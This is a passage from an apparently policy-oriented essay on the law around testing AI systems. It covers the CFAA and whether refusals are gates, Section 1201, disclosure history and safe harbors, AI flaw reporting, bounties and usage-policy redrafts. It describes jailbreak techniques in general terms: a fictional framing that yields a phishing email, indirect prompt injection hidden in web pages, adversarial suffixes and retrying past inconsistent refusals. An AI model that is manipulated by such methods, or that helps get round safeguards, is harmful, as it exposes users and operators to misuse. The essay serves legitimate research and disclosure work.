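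The policy only instructs the department's own lawyers. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that it also does not affect civil liability, so a company can still sue someone whom the government would not charge. Under the policy, prosecutors treat a person as unauthorized once she has received and understood a clear written order to stop.

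The term "security flaw" also poses a problem for AI testers. It clearly covers a chatbot that can be prompted to reveal another customer's data, but less clearly covers one that ranks Black applicants lower or one that gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice. The last part of the definition mentions safety as well as security, which helps, but a cautious university lawyer might not want to rely on it.

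### Is a refusal a gate?

Suppose a tester with a paid account asks a chatbot for a phishing email. It refuses, so she asks for a scene in a novel where a character reads a phishing email aloud, and gets the full text. The CFAA could apply to her if she bypassed a restriction on access, but not if she only misused access she already had. Lawyers who have studied the question disagree about which she did.

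The argument that the gate is closed relies on a comparison with an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a box meant for something like a name. A badly built website passes the commands to its database, which may return every customer's records. Although the attacker uses a public form and breaks no password, the computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr and others regard this as illegal. An article in Lawfare argues that courts should treat prompt injection (input written to make a model ignore its instructions) the same way, since both get a system to do something that its code normally prevents. It also argues that a person who makes a model generate forbidden text has "obtained information", as the CFAA requires, even though the text was not stored in any file.

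*Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, describes how *Van Buren* could lead to the opposite answer for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that someone else's AI system later reads and obeys. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access, which the article treats as a gap in the law. The argument is simpler for the tester with the phishing email. She was allowed to use the chatbot, typed into the same box as everyone else and entered no part of the system that was closed to her, since the refusal limited only what the model would write.

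The better answer probably depends on what the refusal was protecting, so it makes sense that *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, considers different types of prompt injection separately. If a shop connects a chatbot to its customer database and a stranger gets it to reveal someone's address, the stranger has taken stored information from the equivalent of Folder X. SQL injection is a good comparison for that case but a poor one for the phishing email, because the email did not exist until the model wrote it and nobody else had a right to keep it private.

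Treating every refusal as a gate would also revive the problem that troubled Judge Wu, because models do not refuse consistently. If a safeguard failed at random 5% of the time, someone who repeated a question 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. She could not tell whether she had broken into a computer or just been persistent, and a criminal law should make that clear.

### The first appeals ruling on AI agents

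The first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents faced the question of who is using the computer when an AI system acts for a person. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

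On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's holding that when a customer sends the assistant to the store, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Amazon was therefore unlikely to win against Perplexity under the CFAA or California's similar law. The court was reviewing a preliminary order on a limited record, so Amazon could still produce facts that change the result.

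The ruling could help researchers who collect data through volunteers. New York University's browser extension also ran on the computers of people who were allowed to use Facebook, so by the same reasoning the volunteers, not the university, would have accessed the site. That would protect the people who build such tools better than the people who use them, because a company could still direct its objections at the users.

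The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will respond by relying more on their terms of service. LinkedIn had already shown that this could work.

### The law against breaking digital locks

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, mainly to stop people from copying films and music. It bans getting around any technology that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is copyrighted too, so the ban also covers locks on the software in cars, phones and televisions. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss, as a contract claim usually requires. If a jailbreak counted as circumvention, a tester who jailbroke a chatbot 300 times could owe between $60,000 and $750,000.

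Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption, first granted in 2015, covers good-faith security research and defines it in nearly the same words as the Justice Department's policy. The researcher must work on a device she lawfully acquired or have authorization from the system's owner or operator. The exemption therefore helps someone like log4j, who was taking apart a television at home, but not someone who wants to test ChatGPT without permission, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers.

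### The request to cover AI

In the cycle that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The bug bounty company HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted the proposed exemption to also cover other harmful output, such as discrimination and synthetic sexual images. They pointed out that the existing exemption might not apply, since a racist answer is not obviously a security flaw. Academic researchers joined them, including some who had proposed the safe harbors after Midjourney's bans.

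According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters described testers who avoided research for fear of lawsuits or of losing their accounts, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the many signatures on the open letter for safe harbors as evidence that unclear law was discouraging people. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

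None of the listed opponents was an AI developer. The organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that the exemption would cover disc players with AI features. ACT, a trade association for app makers, said the proposal was so open-ended that it could damage "all software markets". The most important argument came from a coalition of copyright owners. Its lawyer said at the hearing that if researchers were abandoning projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, an exemption would change nothing, because the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

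### Why the Copyright Office refused

Register Shira Perlmutter recommended against the exemption in October 2024 because she concluded that Section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers. The Librarian followed her advice. She did not think the research was harmful or unimportant. She found that it probably did not infringe copyright, and that if it did, all four factors that courts weigh would favor fair use.

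The supporters had described three barriers, and she thought that none of the usual ways around them counted as circumvention.

| Barrier | How testers get around it | Why Section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opening a new account after a ban, or borrowing a colleague's | The tester enters valid login details, so the login system is working as designed |
| Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time | Spacing out the requests, or changing internet addresses | Spacing out requests keeps within the limit, and blocking some addresses leaves other ways in |
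| Guardrails | Jailbreak prompts | A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through anyway, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

On the last point, she cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. Under Section 1201, a lock requires something like a key, and these filters let most of this content through without one. She was least sure about adversarial suffixes, strings of seemingly random characters that testers add to a prompt to make a model comply. They come closest to traditional lock-breaking, but she doubted that they disabled a safeguard any more than a cleverly worded question does.

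This reasoning also supports the view that a refusal is not a gate under the CFAA. But it concerns a different statute, and a court could decide that a safeguard too weak to protect a copyrighted work still marks a limit on authorization.

Perlmutter also used the researchers' own evidence against them. One study had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main tests because its maker, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. She accepted that this had hindered the research but saw no sign that copyright law was involved. Southen had opened new accounts after his ban and finished his project, and nothing showed that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201. Longpre and colleagues had argued for a second kind of protection because a promise not to sue would not prevent suspensions. Perlmutter cited that point as a reason an exemption would not solve the problem.

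Her conclusion about the cause is convincing, because every documented obstacle was something a company had done to an account. But the standard of proof made it hard for the researchers to win. People who drop a project for fear of a lawsuit rarely write a paper about it, and publishing one shows that the researcher was not deterred.

The refusal still left testers better off. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news" because a federal agency had written that jailbreak prompts and replacement accounts do not by themselves violate Section 1201. HackerOne welcomed the clarity in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* but noted that the ruling fell short of the full protection the exemption's supporters had requested. An exemption would have had the force of law for three years, whereas a judge may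 ignore Perlmutter's analysis, which she based on a record she repeatedly called thin. She also warned that hacking into a login system could still violate the law.

Perlmutter invited researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 itself was hindering them. The next cycle has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security-research exemption should last until October 2030.

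### Britain's slower reform

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also makes unauthorized access a crime, and it has no public-interest defense. British judges faced *Van Buren*'s question more than twenty years before the Supreme Court did. In *DPP v. Bignell* (1997), two police officers had obtained car registration details from the police computer for private reasons, and the court held that this was not unauthorized access. Two years later, the House of Lords criticized that reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts not assigned to her. It held that permission to view some records does not extend to others of the same kind.

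Campaigners have been pressing for reform of the UK's Computer Misuse Act since at least January 2020, according to Computer Weekly. On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and comply with certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. By May 2026, the government had included the reform in its planned National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents people in the security industry who want reform, called this "a genuine turning point" in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

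The proposal's details disappointed some of the people it was meant to help. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said that researchers had hoped for a defense covering good-faith security research in general but that the proposal was "much narrower", according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform limited protections*. CyberUp had argued in April that Britain was falling behind other countries in protecting researchers, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026).

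Some of those countries already provide a legal defense. Since February 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, as long as they do no more than the search requires, do not intend harm, and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. Portugal adopted a similar rule in December 2025. It forbids methods such as phishing and requires researchers to delete any data they obtained within ten days after the flaw is fixed.

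A defense of this kind is firmer than the Justice Department's policy, because a court has to apply it and a new minister can't simply withdraw it. The Belgian version also requires researchers to get the cybersecurity center's consent before they disclose a flaw. That is safer than leaving the decision to the company whose product failed, but a journalist would still need an official's permission to publish. Both laws were written for conventional security flaws, so someone who had shown that a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers dangerous answers might first have to persuade a prosecutor that this was a vulnerability.

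## How vulnerability disclosure replaced legal threats with permission

Companies can protect the people who test their products by giving them permission, without waiting for a legislature to act. Many software companies now do this through vulnerability disclosure policies. The change took about two decades, and several organizations tried legal threats first, which achieved little.

### Cisco, the Boston subway and DJI

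In 2005, Michael Lynn of the network security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS) worked out how to take full control of a Cisco router by exploiting a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than it has room for and overwrites neighboring memory. Such errors are common, and Cisco's routers handled nearly all internet traffic, as Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap* explains. Lynn planned to present his work that July at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Cisco persuaded ISS to cancel the talk, and Cisco employees ripped his paper out of every printed copy of the proceedings. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway.

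Cisco then asked a court to stop Lynn from disclosing anything more, arguing that he had obtained a trade secret illegally through reverse engineering. The two sides settled almost at once, and Lynn agreed never to repeat the information and to return any Cisco source code he had, according to AP's *Cisco, Security Researcher Settle Dispute* (2005). Cisco maintained in its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) that it objected to how Lynn had handled the flaw, not to his finding it.

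Cisco said that software it had released since April already fixed the flaw, according to an article reposted on the Information Security News mailing list. Silence could still have helped customers who had not updated, and Lynn's technique might have worked with other, undiscovered overflows. But those customers also needed to know how serious the flaw was, and copies of the slides were already online, though ISS was trying to stop websites from hosting them.

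Three years later, the MIT students Zackary Anderson, Russell Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa planned to present weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare system at DEFCON, another Las Vegas conference. They could load a ticket with up to $655.36 using an inexpensive magnetic stripe writer, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued them and MIT just before the talk. According to EFF, which represented the students, the authority claimed that telling an audience about the flaws would violate the CFAA.

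On August 9, 2008, the day before the talk, a judge ordered the students not to provide any "program, information, software code, or command" that would help someone attack the fare system, according to their filing in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al*. The authority had asked for a broader order that would also forbid them from "publicly stating or indicating" that the system's security had been compromised, according to the Digital Media Law Project. A thief who knows that a ticket can be forged still doesn't know how to forge one, so this request would have protected the authority's reputation much more than its fares.

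Another judge, George O'Toole, later lifted the order and refused to replace it with a five-month injunction, but the conference was already over. The attempt to keep the flaws secret had also failed. A reader quoted in Slashdot's *EFF To Appeal Court Order Vs. Subway Hack Demo* pointed out that the authority had revealed more about them in a public court filing than the students had meant to present.

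DJI, a Chinese drone maker, threatened a researcher after inviting people to look for flaws. In August 2017, it offered rewards of $100 to $30,000 (Meyer, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*, 2017). The researcher, Kevin Finisterre, found that he could open customers' flight logs and uploaded images, including photos of passports and driver's licenses. Some of the logs came from accounts with government and military addresses (Techdirt, *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA*, 2017).

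While Finisterre was negotiating a nondisclosure agreement, DJI's legal department sent him a notice that he might face charges under the CFAA, according to SecurityWeek. Lawyers told him that signing would be "extremely risky". DJI's final offer contained no protection from legal action, so he gave up a $30,000 reward and published his findings that November. In a statement carried by The Next Web (2017), DJI acknowledged sending a draft legal letter about his unauthorized use of the data, but said he had rejected standard terms.

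DJI had a good reason to want silence until it had secured the data, because anyone who learned of the flaw could have copied the passports. After that, silence would mainly have kept customers from learning that their documents had been exposed. The reward program also left Finisterre worse off in one respect, because he told DJI who he was and what he had opened before it promised him anything.

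### Deadlines and standing permission

Each of these organizations could justify a short delay, but Cisco got a promise of permanent silence and the Boston authority asked for five months. Coordinated disclosure limits the delay. The finder reports the flaw to the company privately, then publishes once the fix is out or a deadline has passed.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between researchers and companies since 1988, normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the company. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. Waiting to publish avoids giving attackers a head start, and a deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

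The US government encouraged the practice and then required it of its own agencies. In July 2017, a month before DJI announced its rewards, the Justice Department published *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems*. The voluntary framework advised organizations to state in advance which systems outsiders may test, which methods they may use and how they should handle any data they find. A clear description of what the owner authorizes makes a tester much less likely to violate the CFAA. DJI, by contrast, was still negotiating terms with Finisterre after he had found the flaw.

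In September 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which gave federal civilian agencies 180 days to publish disclosure policies and two years to extend them to every system reachable from the internet. Each agency had to promise not to recommend or pursue legal action against people who tried in good faith to follow its policy. It could not demand their names or admit only vetted testers. It could ask them to wait for a reasonable, limited time before publishing what they found, but could not otherwise restrict what they told others.

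The directive does not apply to companies, so someone who finds a flaw in a federal agency's website has a firmer right to publish it than someone who finds the same flaw in a company's website.

### What a safe-harbor text contains

Most disclosure policies include a legal safe harbor, and the wording has become fairly standard. The bug bounty company HackerOne introduced a model text, the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, in 2022. GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, has a longer safe harbor that refers to specific laws. The table below draws on both.

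| Part | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | GitHub treats research within its policy as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar laws | Removes the central element of a computer-fraud claim |
| Section 1201 | GitHub: "We waive any potential DMCA claim against you" for bypassing its protections | Gives up claims over digital locks |
| Conflicting terms | HackerOne: "We waive any relevant restriction in our Terms of Service" | Stops the contract from forbidding what the policy invites |
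| Lawsuits by others | HackerOne: the company "will take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith | Gives the researcher a helpful witness, but not a lawyer or money |
| Duties | HackerOne: testing "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" | Excludes extortion and reckless testing |

The authorization clause protects researchers from criminal charges as well as lawsuits, because if a computer's owner has authorized the access, there is no unauthorized access to prosecute. A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. The waiver of conflicting terms is necessary because a researcher might otherwise follow the disclosure policy exactly and still breach a circumvention clause in the terms of service.

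The clause on lawsuits by others is the weakest, because a company can't authorize anyone to test another company's servers, even if its own website runs on them. GitHub says it will not defend researchers or cover their costs. But before it shares even the anonymous parts of a report with another affected company, it requires that company to promise in writing not to take legal action over the report.

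HackerOne also recommends that a company offering safe harbor should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not be able to withdraw the protection afterward. GitHub's text fails the first condition because GitHub reserves "the sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith.

Neither text includes a technical safe harbor, so a researcher could still lose her account.

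### How scope, secrecy and timing limit the permission

The safe harbor in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers only technical flaws in the company's websites and applications, such as SQL injection. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with what the models write. Following this policy therefore probably does not count as the "prior authorization" that Anthropic's usage policy requires for testing Claude's guardrails. Anthropic still asks people to email it about jailbreaks, but the disclosure policy does not protect the testing that finds them.

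Anthropic also controls when researchers can publish. In the version of its public bug bounty policy dated May 7, 2026, as recorded by HackerOne, Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a flaw "until you have received written confirmation from us". It says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no deadline for the confirmation. If it never came, a researcher would have to stay silent or risk losing the safe harbor, which depends on Anthropic's "sole determination" of good faith. Many companies ask for similar control.

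When Anthropic reports flaws in other organizations' software, it does not give them that control. It uses Claude to find flaws in widely used open-source software, notifies the maintainers privately, and publishes details on a set timeline, according to an Anthropic dashboard. For high-severity flaws reported from January 1, 2027, it will shorten the wait before publication from 90 days to 30, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. If Anthropic considers 30 days enough for other people's software, it could reasonably accept some fixed limit for its own.

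A company can also make a reward conditional on secrecy. If a researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement, the company's request to wait becomes a contractual duty, and she may owe damages if she breaks it. The company could not easily get a court to impose that duty, as the Boston authority discovered.

### Why flaws in AI models are harder to report

Conventional security flaws are usually easy to confirm. If a string of characters opens another customer's account, it will normally work every time until someone fixes the code. Language models are less consistent. Suppose a prompt gets a dangerous answer 2% of the time, and an engineer at the company tries it ten times. The chance that the engineer never sees the dangerous answer is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The company could then honestly reject the report because it couldn't reproduce the problem.

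Checking a fix takes even more work. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, someone has to run about 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. An outsider who does this will send thousands of nearly identical dangerous prompts, which can get their account suspended. Some flaws also show up only when many answers are compared. For example, a model that ranks one group of job applicants slightly lower than another may give a plausible reason each time.

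A flaw in a model may also have no patch. Engineers can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but they usually can't find and correct a faulty line of code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic responded with an improved safety classifier after researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Such a fix usually causes more false alarms. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, in which the lack of a near-term fix may raise the rating.

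Waiting 90 days makes sense if the company can use the time to remove the danger. If it can't, the public may only learn about the problem later. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, tries to deal with this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it limits to clear flaws that attackers could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix, including the most severe jailbreaks. It treats most problems with a model's behavior, such as those that affect users' wellbeing, separately, and wants to remain free to publish research that puts pressure on developers. A report that a chatbot flatters depressed users gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit, so there is much less reason to delay it.

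A single jailbreak may work on models from several companies. Conventional software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but their makers can search for that component. Models trained separately may share a weakness without sharing any code, and often the only way to find out is to test each one. A researcher who tests them to learn which companies to warn may break several companies' terms. When the affected model is open-weight, its maker can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

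Finally, the proof may itself be dangerous. A researcher who takes control of a computer can demonstrate it by making the machine open a harmless program, but one who wants to show that a model will explain how to make a biological weapon may end up with the explanation. Keeping the method and the output secret is then easy to justify, even after the company has blocked the original prompt, because the information is still dangerous.

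### A common form and a shared center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, proposed a reporting system for AI flaws. One of them, Shayne Longpre, had led the 2024 proposal for safe harbors. Longpre and Appel (2025) announced the new proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* and explained that it was needed because many researchers never report the flaws they find, while others tell only one developer.

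The group designed a standard AI Flaw Report and a checklist to help outside evaluators work responsibly. They wrote legal language that companies could adopt to protect good-faith research, and proposed "flaw bounties", which would extend rewards beyond conventional security flaws. They also recommended a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone affected.

The center would help most directly with weaknesses shared by several companies' models. Anthropic currently asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. Someone with a jailbreak that works on six companies' models would have to find six contacts, follow six policies and perhaps negotiate six publication dates. With the center, she could file one report, and a single deadline could apply to every company. The center would also build up a record of which developers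 respond, which no individual researcher can easily compile.

Such a center would need very good security, because it would hold a large collection of working attacks on widely used models. Its staff would also have to decide which companies to notify, and a developer left off the list would learn of the flaw later than its competitors. The center could not protect anyone from a ban, because only the companies control their accounts.

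A standard reporting form is less ambitious but could help sooner. If researchers routinely stated the model version, the number of attempts and the number of failures, a company could distinguish a flaw that appears 2% of the time from one that its engineer failed to reproduce. Other researchers could also check whether the flaw remained after an update.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

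On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers could adopt. Its legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy did not necessarily cover all AI research.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* follows the structure of the company's earlier text but defines research more broadly. It covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a biased ranking or a dangerous answer to a teenager would qualify even if it isn't a security flaw. A company that adopts the statement also promises not to take legal action over bypassed safeguards, which would cover jailbreaks, and exempts researchers from conflicting terms "on a limited basis".

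The protection covers researchers only if they report their work to the company and use what they learn "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the system or its users. Southen was gathering evidence that Midjourney had copied films, and the New York Times was preparing a lawsuit. Either could argue that exposing a company's conduct benefits the public, but neither was mainly trying to make an image generator or a chatbot safer. A journalist who refused to show a company her findings before publication could also fall outside the protection.

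HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Once a company opts in, it can't switch the AI version off without going through HackerOne, which makes it harder to withdraw quietly. Opting in doesn't add any systems to the company's program, so a company could display the badge and still leave its main chatbot out of scope.

HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the text, though it listed Anthropic among its customers. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, the AI safe harbor field is blank, and the policy uses Anthropic's own narrower wording. The blank field doesn't prove that Anthropic declined the text. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research, and neither company responded to its request for comment. OpenAI chooses members of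 its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions the work itself. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers, not researchers, and that none contains a safe harbor for security research done with an AI model's help. A Michigan bill would make large developers plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer worried about that duty might restrict everyone who uses its models for security work, including people testing their own systems.

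### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

Both companies now pay outsiders to find some flaws in their models, although their largest public programs exclude ordinary jailbreaks.

| Program | What it looks for | Reward for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | None |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Up to $35,000 |
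| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls | None |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success |

A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. OpenAI also has a program for conventional security flaws, where it raised the top reward to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

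Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorized red teaming. This gives researchers a way to get permission and reduces the risk of an accidental ban. But participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they took part, but they cannot disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. They also cannot reveal details of the classifiers or information about the models they tested. Anthropic may publish the data they submit and use it indefinitely.

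The biological subject matter justifies much of this secrecy, since the test questions and successful answers could help someone plan an attack. Secrecy about results is harder to justify on those grounds, because a participant could state how long it took to defeat a safeguard, or how long Anthropic took to respond, without revealing the method. Under the current rules, the people who know most about how well these safeguards work need the company's permission to tell anyone. OpenAI's biology program, which OpenAI (2026) made permanent in July, also requires applicants to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

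In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers some conduct the company used to treat mainly as a violation. The program accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning, which was the subject of the warnings OpenAI sent to ChatGPT users in 2024. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans. So OpenAI can evidently distinguish a person who reports such a flaw from one who exploits it, at least when the person has joined a program.

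OpenAI's program pays for reports of attacks that hijack a user's agent through hidden instructions only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold spares staff from investigating flukes and helps them decide quickly what to pay for, but it is a poor measure of danger because it excludes serious flaws. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, but if 10,000 people's agents read a web page containing it, the attacker would hijack about 1,000 of them.

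The program is poorly suited to the failures alleged in the Raine case. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A safeguard that weakens over months of conversation could clearly harm users, but the problem may have no discrete fix. A researcher who documented it might therefore earn nothing. She could also be breaking the company's ban on unsolicited safety testing, unless OpenAI accepted the work under the program or its safe harbor.

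## How to draft a usage policy that prevents harm without controlling scrutiny

When no bounty or disclosure program covers a test, the tester has only the usage policy to go by. Anthropic's policy requires her to ask first, and OpenAI's appears to forbid the test unless the company invited it. A company could change these rules without giving up its power to stop fraud, theft or dangerous uses. It would need to redraft several clauses and change how its staff enforce them, because better clauses do little for someone if the company closes their account without explanation.

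### Permission to test the company's own product

OpenAI already has a rule that forbids a harmful purpose without restricting the underlying activity. It bars customers from using its models' output to train competing models, even if they collected the output for an evaluation. The same section permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". A customer can therefore ask ChatGPT 10,000 questions and publish the scores, but can't use the answers to train a rival chatbot.

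OpenAI put its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in a list of ways to hurt people, alongside terrorism and sexual violence, but a test can break the rule without hurting anyone. Anthropic's guardrail clause makes a related mistake by treating getting around the login process and "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as examples of the same offense. Getting around a login may give someone access to other people's data, but a user who types a clever prompt into her own account normally gets only the model's answer.

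Anthropic could also copy exceptions from other sections of its policy into the section that protects Claude, which has no similar exception. The section on computer systems allows research on systems that users own or have permission to test. The section on surveillance exempts journalism and authorized security research, as long as nobody uses them for the purposes it prohibits.

Adding an exception to the guardrail clause alone would not be enough. A researcher who checks whether Claude will describe suicide methods also breaks a separate rule against soliciting them, and one who asks for a fake bank page breaks the rule on phishing. The exception has to cover the whole policy, apart from a few named subjects. Anthropic could replace its clause with something like this:

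> You may not get around our login, payment or account controls, or use Claude's output to harm anyone. Accurate criticism of Anthropic, and evidence used against it, do not count as harm. You may test whether Claude's safeguards work without asking us first, even if the test would otherwise break a rule in this policy, as long as you use only your own accounts and data or those of people who have agreed, stay within our request limits, and use harmful output only to study, report or prove the failure. You need our approval to test whether Claude will help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. We will answer within ten business days and give reasons if we refuse. Nobody may seek sexual material involving children.

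The sentence on criticism is necessary because a company could otherwise count an embarrassing report as harm, as Anthropic's consumer terms arguably allow. The last paragraph answers the objection that some outputs are too dangerous to produce casually. A phishing email hurts nobody until someone sends it, but a leaked recipe for a pathogen could help many people outside the test cause harm. Requiring prior approval makes sense for outputs that dangerous, though outsiders can then check the safeguards against them only with the company's consent.

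A company could abuse this list by adding every subject on which its model performs badly, so it should have to publish a reason for each addition. Some additions would be justified, such as working attacks on software that hospitals still use.

OpenAI's three words could also refer to tests of other companies' systems, so its new clause should separate the two cases:

> You may not use our services to test another organization's systems without its permission. You may test the safety of our services without an invitation. You may write as an invented person, such as a distressed teenager, but may not involve a real person who has not agreed. If our staff or an emergency service responds to an apparent crisis, you must tell them immediately that it is a test.

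The last sentence protects real people in crisis, because staff can't help them while trying to reach an invented child. OpenAI would also have to replace its ban on circumventing safeguards with conditions like those in the redrafted Anthropic clause. Otherwise a researcher could ask a question in a teenager's words but would break the rules if she rephrased it after a refusal.

### Publication of the results

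Companies tried to control published tests long before chatbots existed. In 1983, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database programs, in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, complained to the university. Oracle then added a term to its license that forbade customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent, and other database companies copied it. Engineers still call such terms DeWitt clauses. Some researchers have responded by replacing the names of commercial products with labels such as "DBMS-X", so readers can't tell which product was slow.

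The database companies reasonably worried that a careless or hostile tester could configure a program badly and publish a misleading score. But a company can deal with that by requiring testers to publish their settings. Amazon's cloud terms have long allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose everything others need to repeat them.

New York's attorney general went to court over a similar restriction by Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software. The company told customers not to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its approval, and cited the restriction when it objected to a magazine's unfavorable review of its firewall. In January 2003, a New York trial judge granted an injunction against the restriction. The ruling is narrower than its reputation because the judge relied on the company's phrase "rules and regulations", which could mislead customers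 into thinking that the law forbade reviews. A company that honestly presented its ban as a contract term might have won.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard consumer contracts that stop individuals from publishing a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of a product, or that penalize them for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce it. A subscriber's report on how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice is plausibly a performance assessment, so a clause forbidding her to publish it would probably be void.

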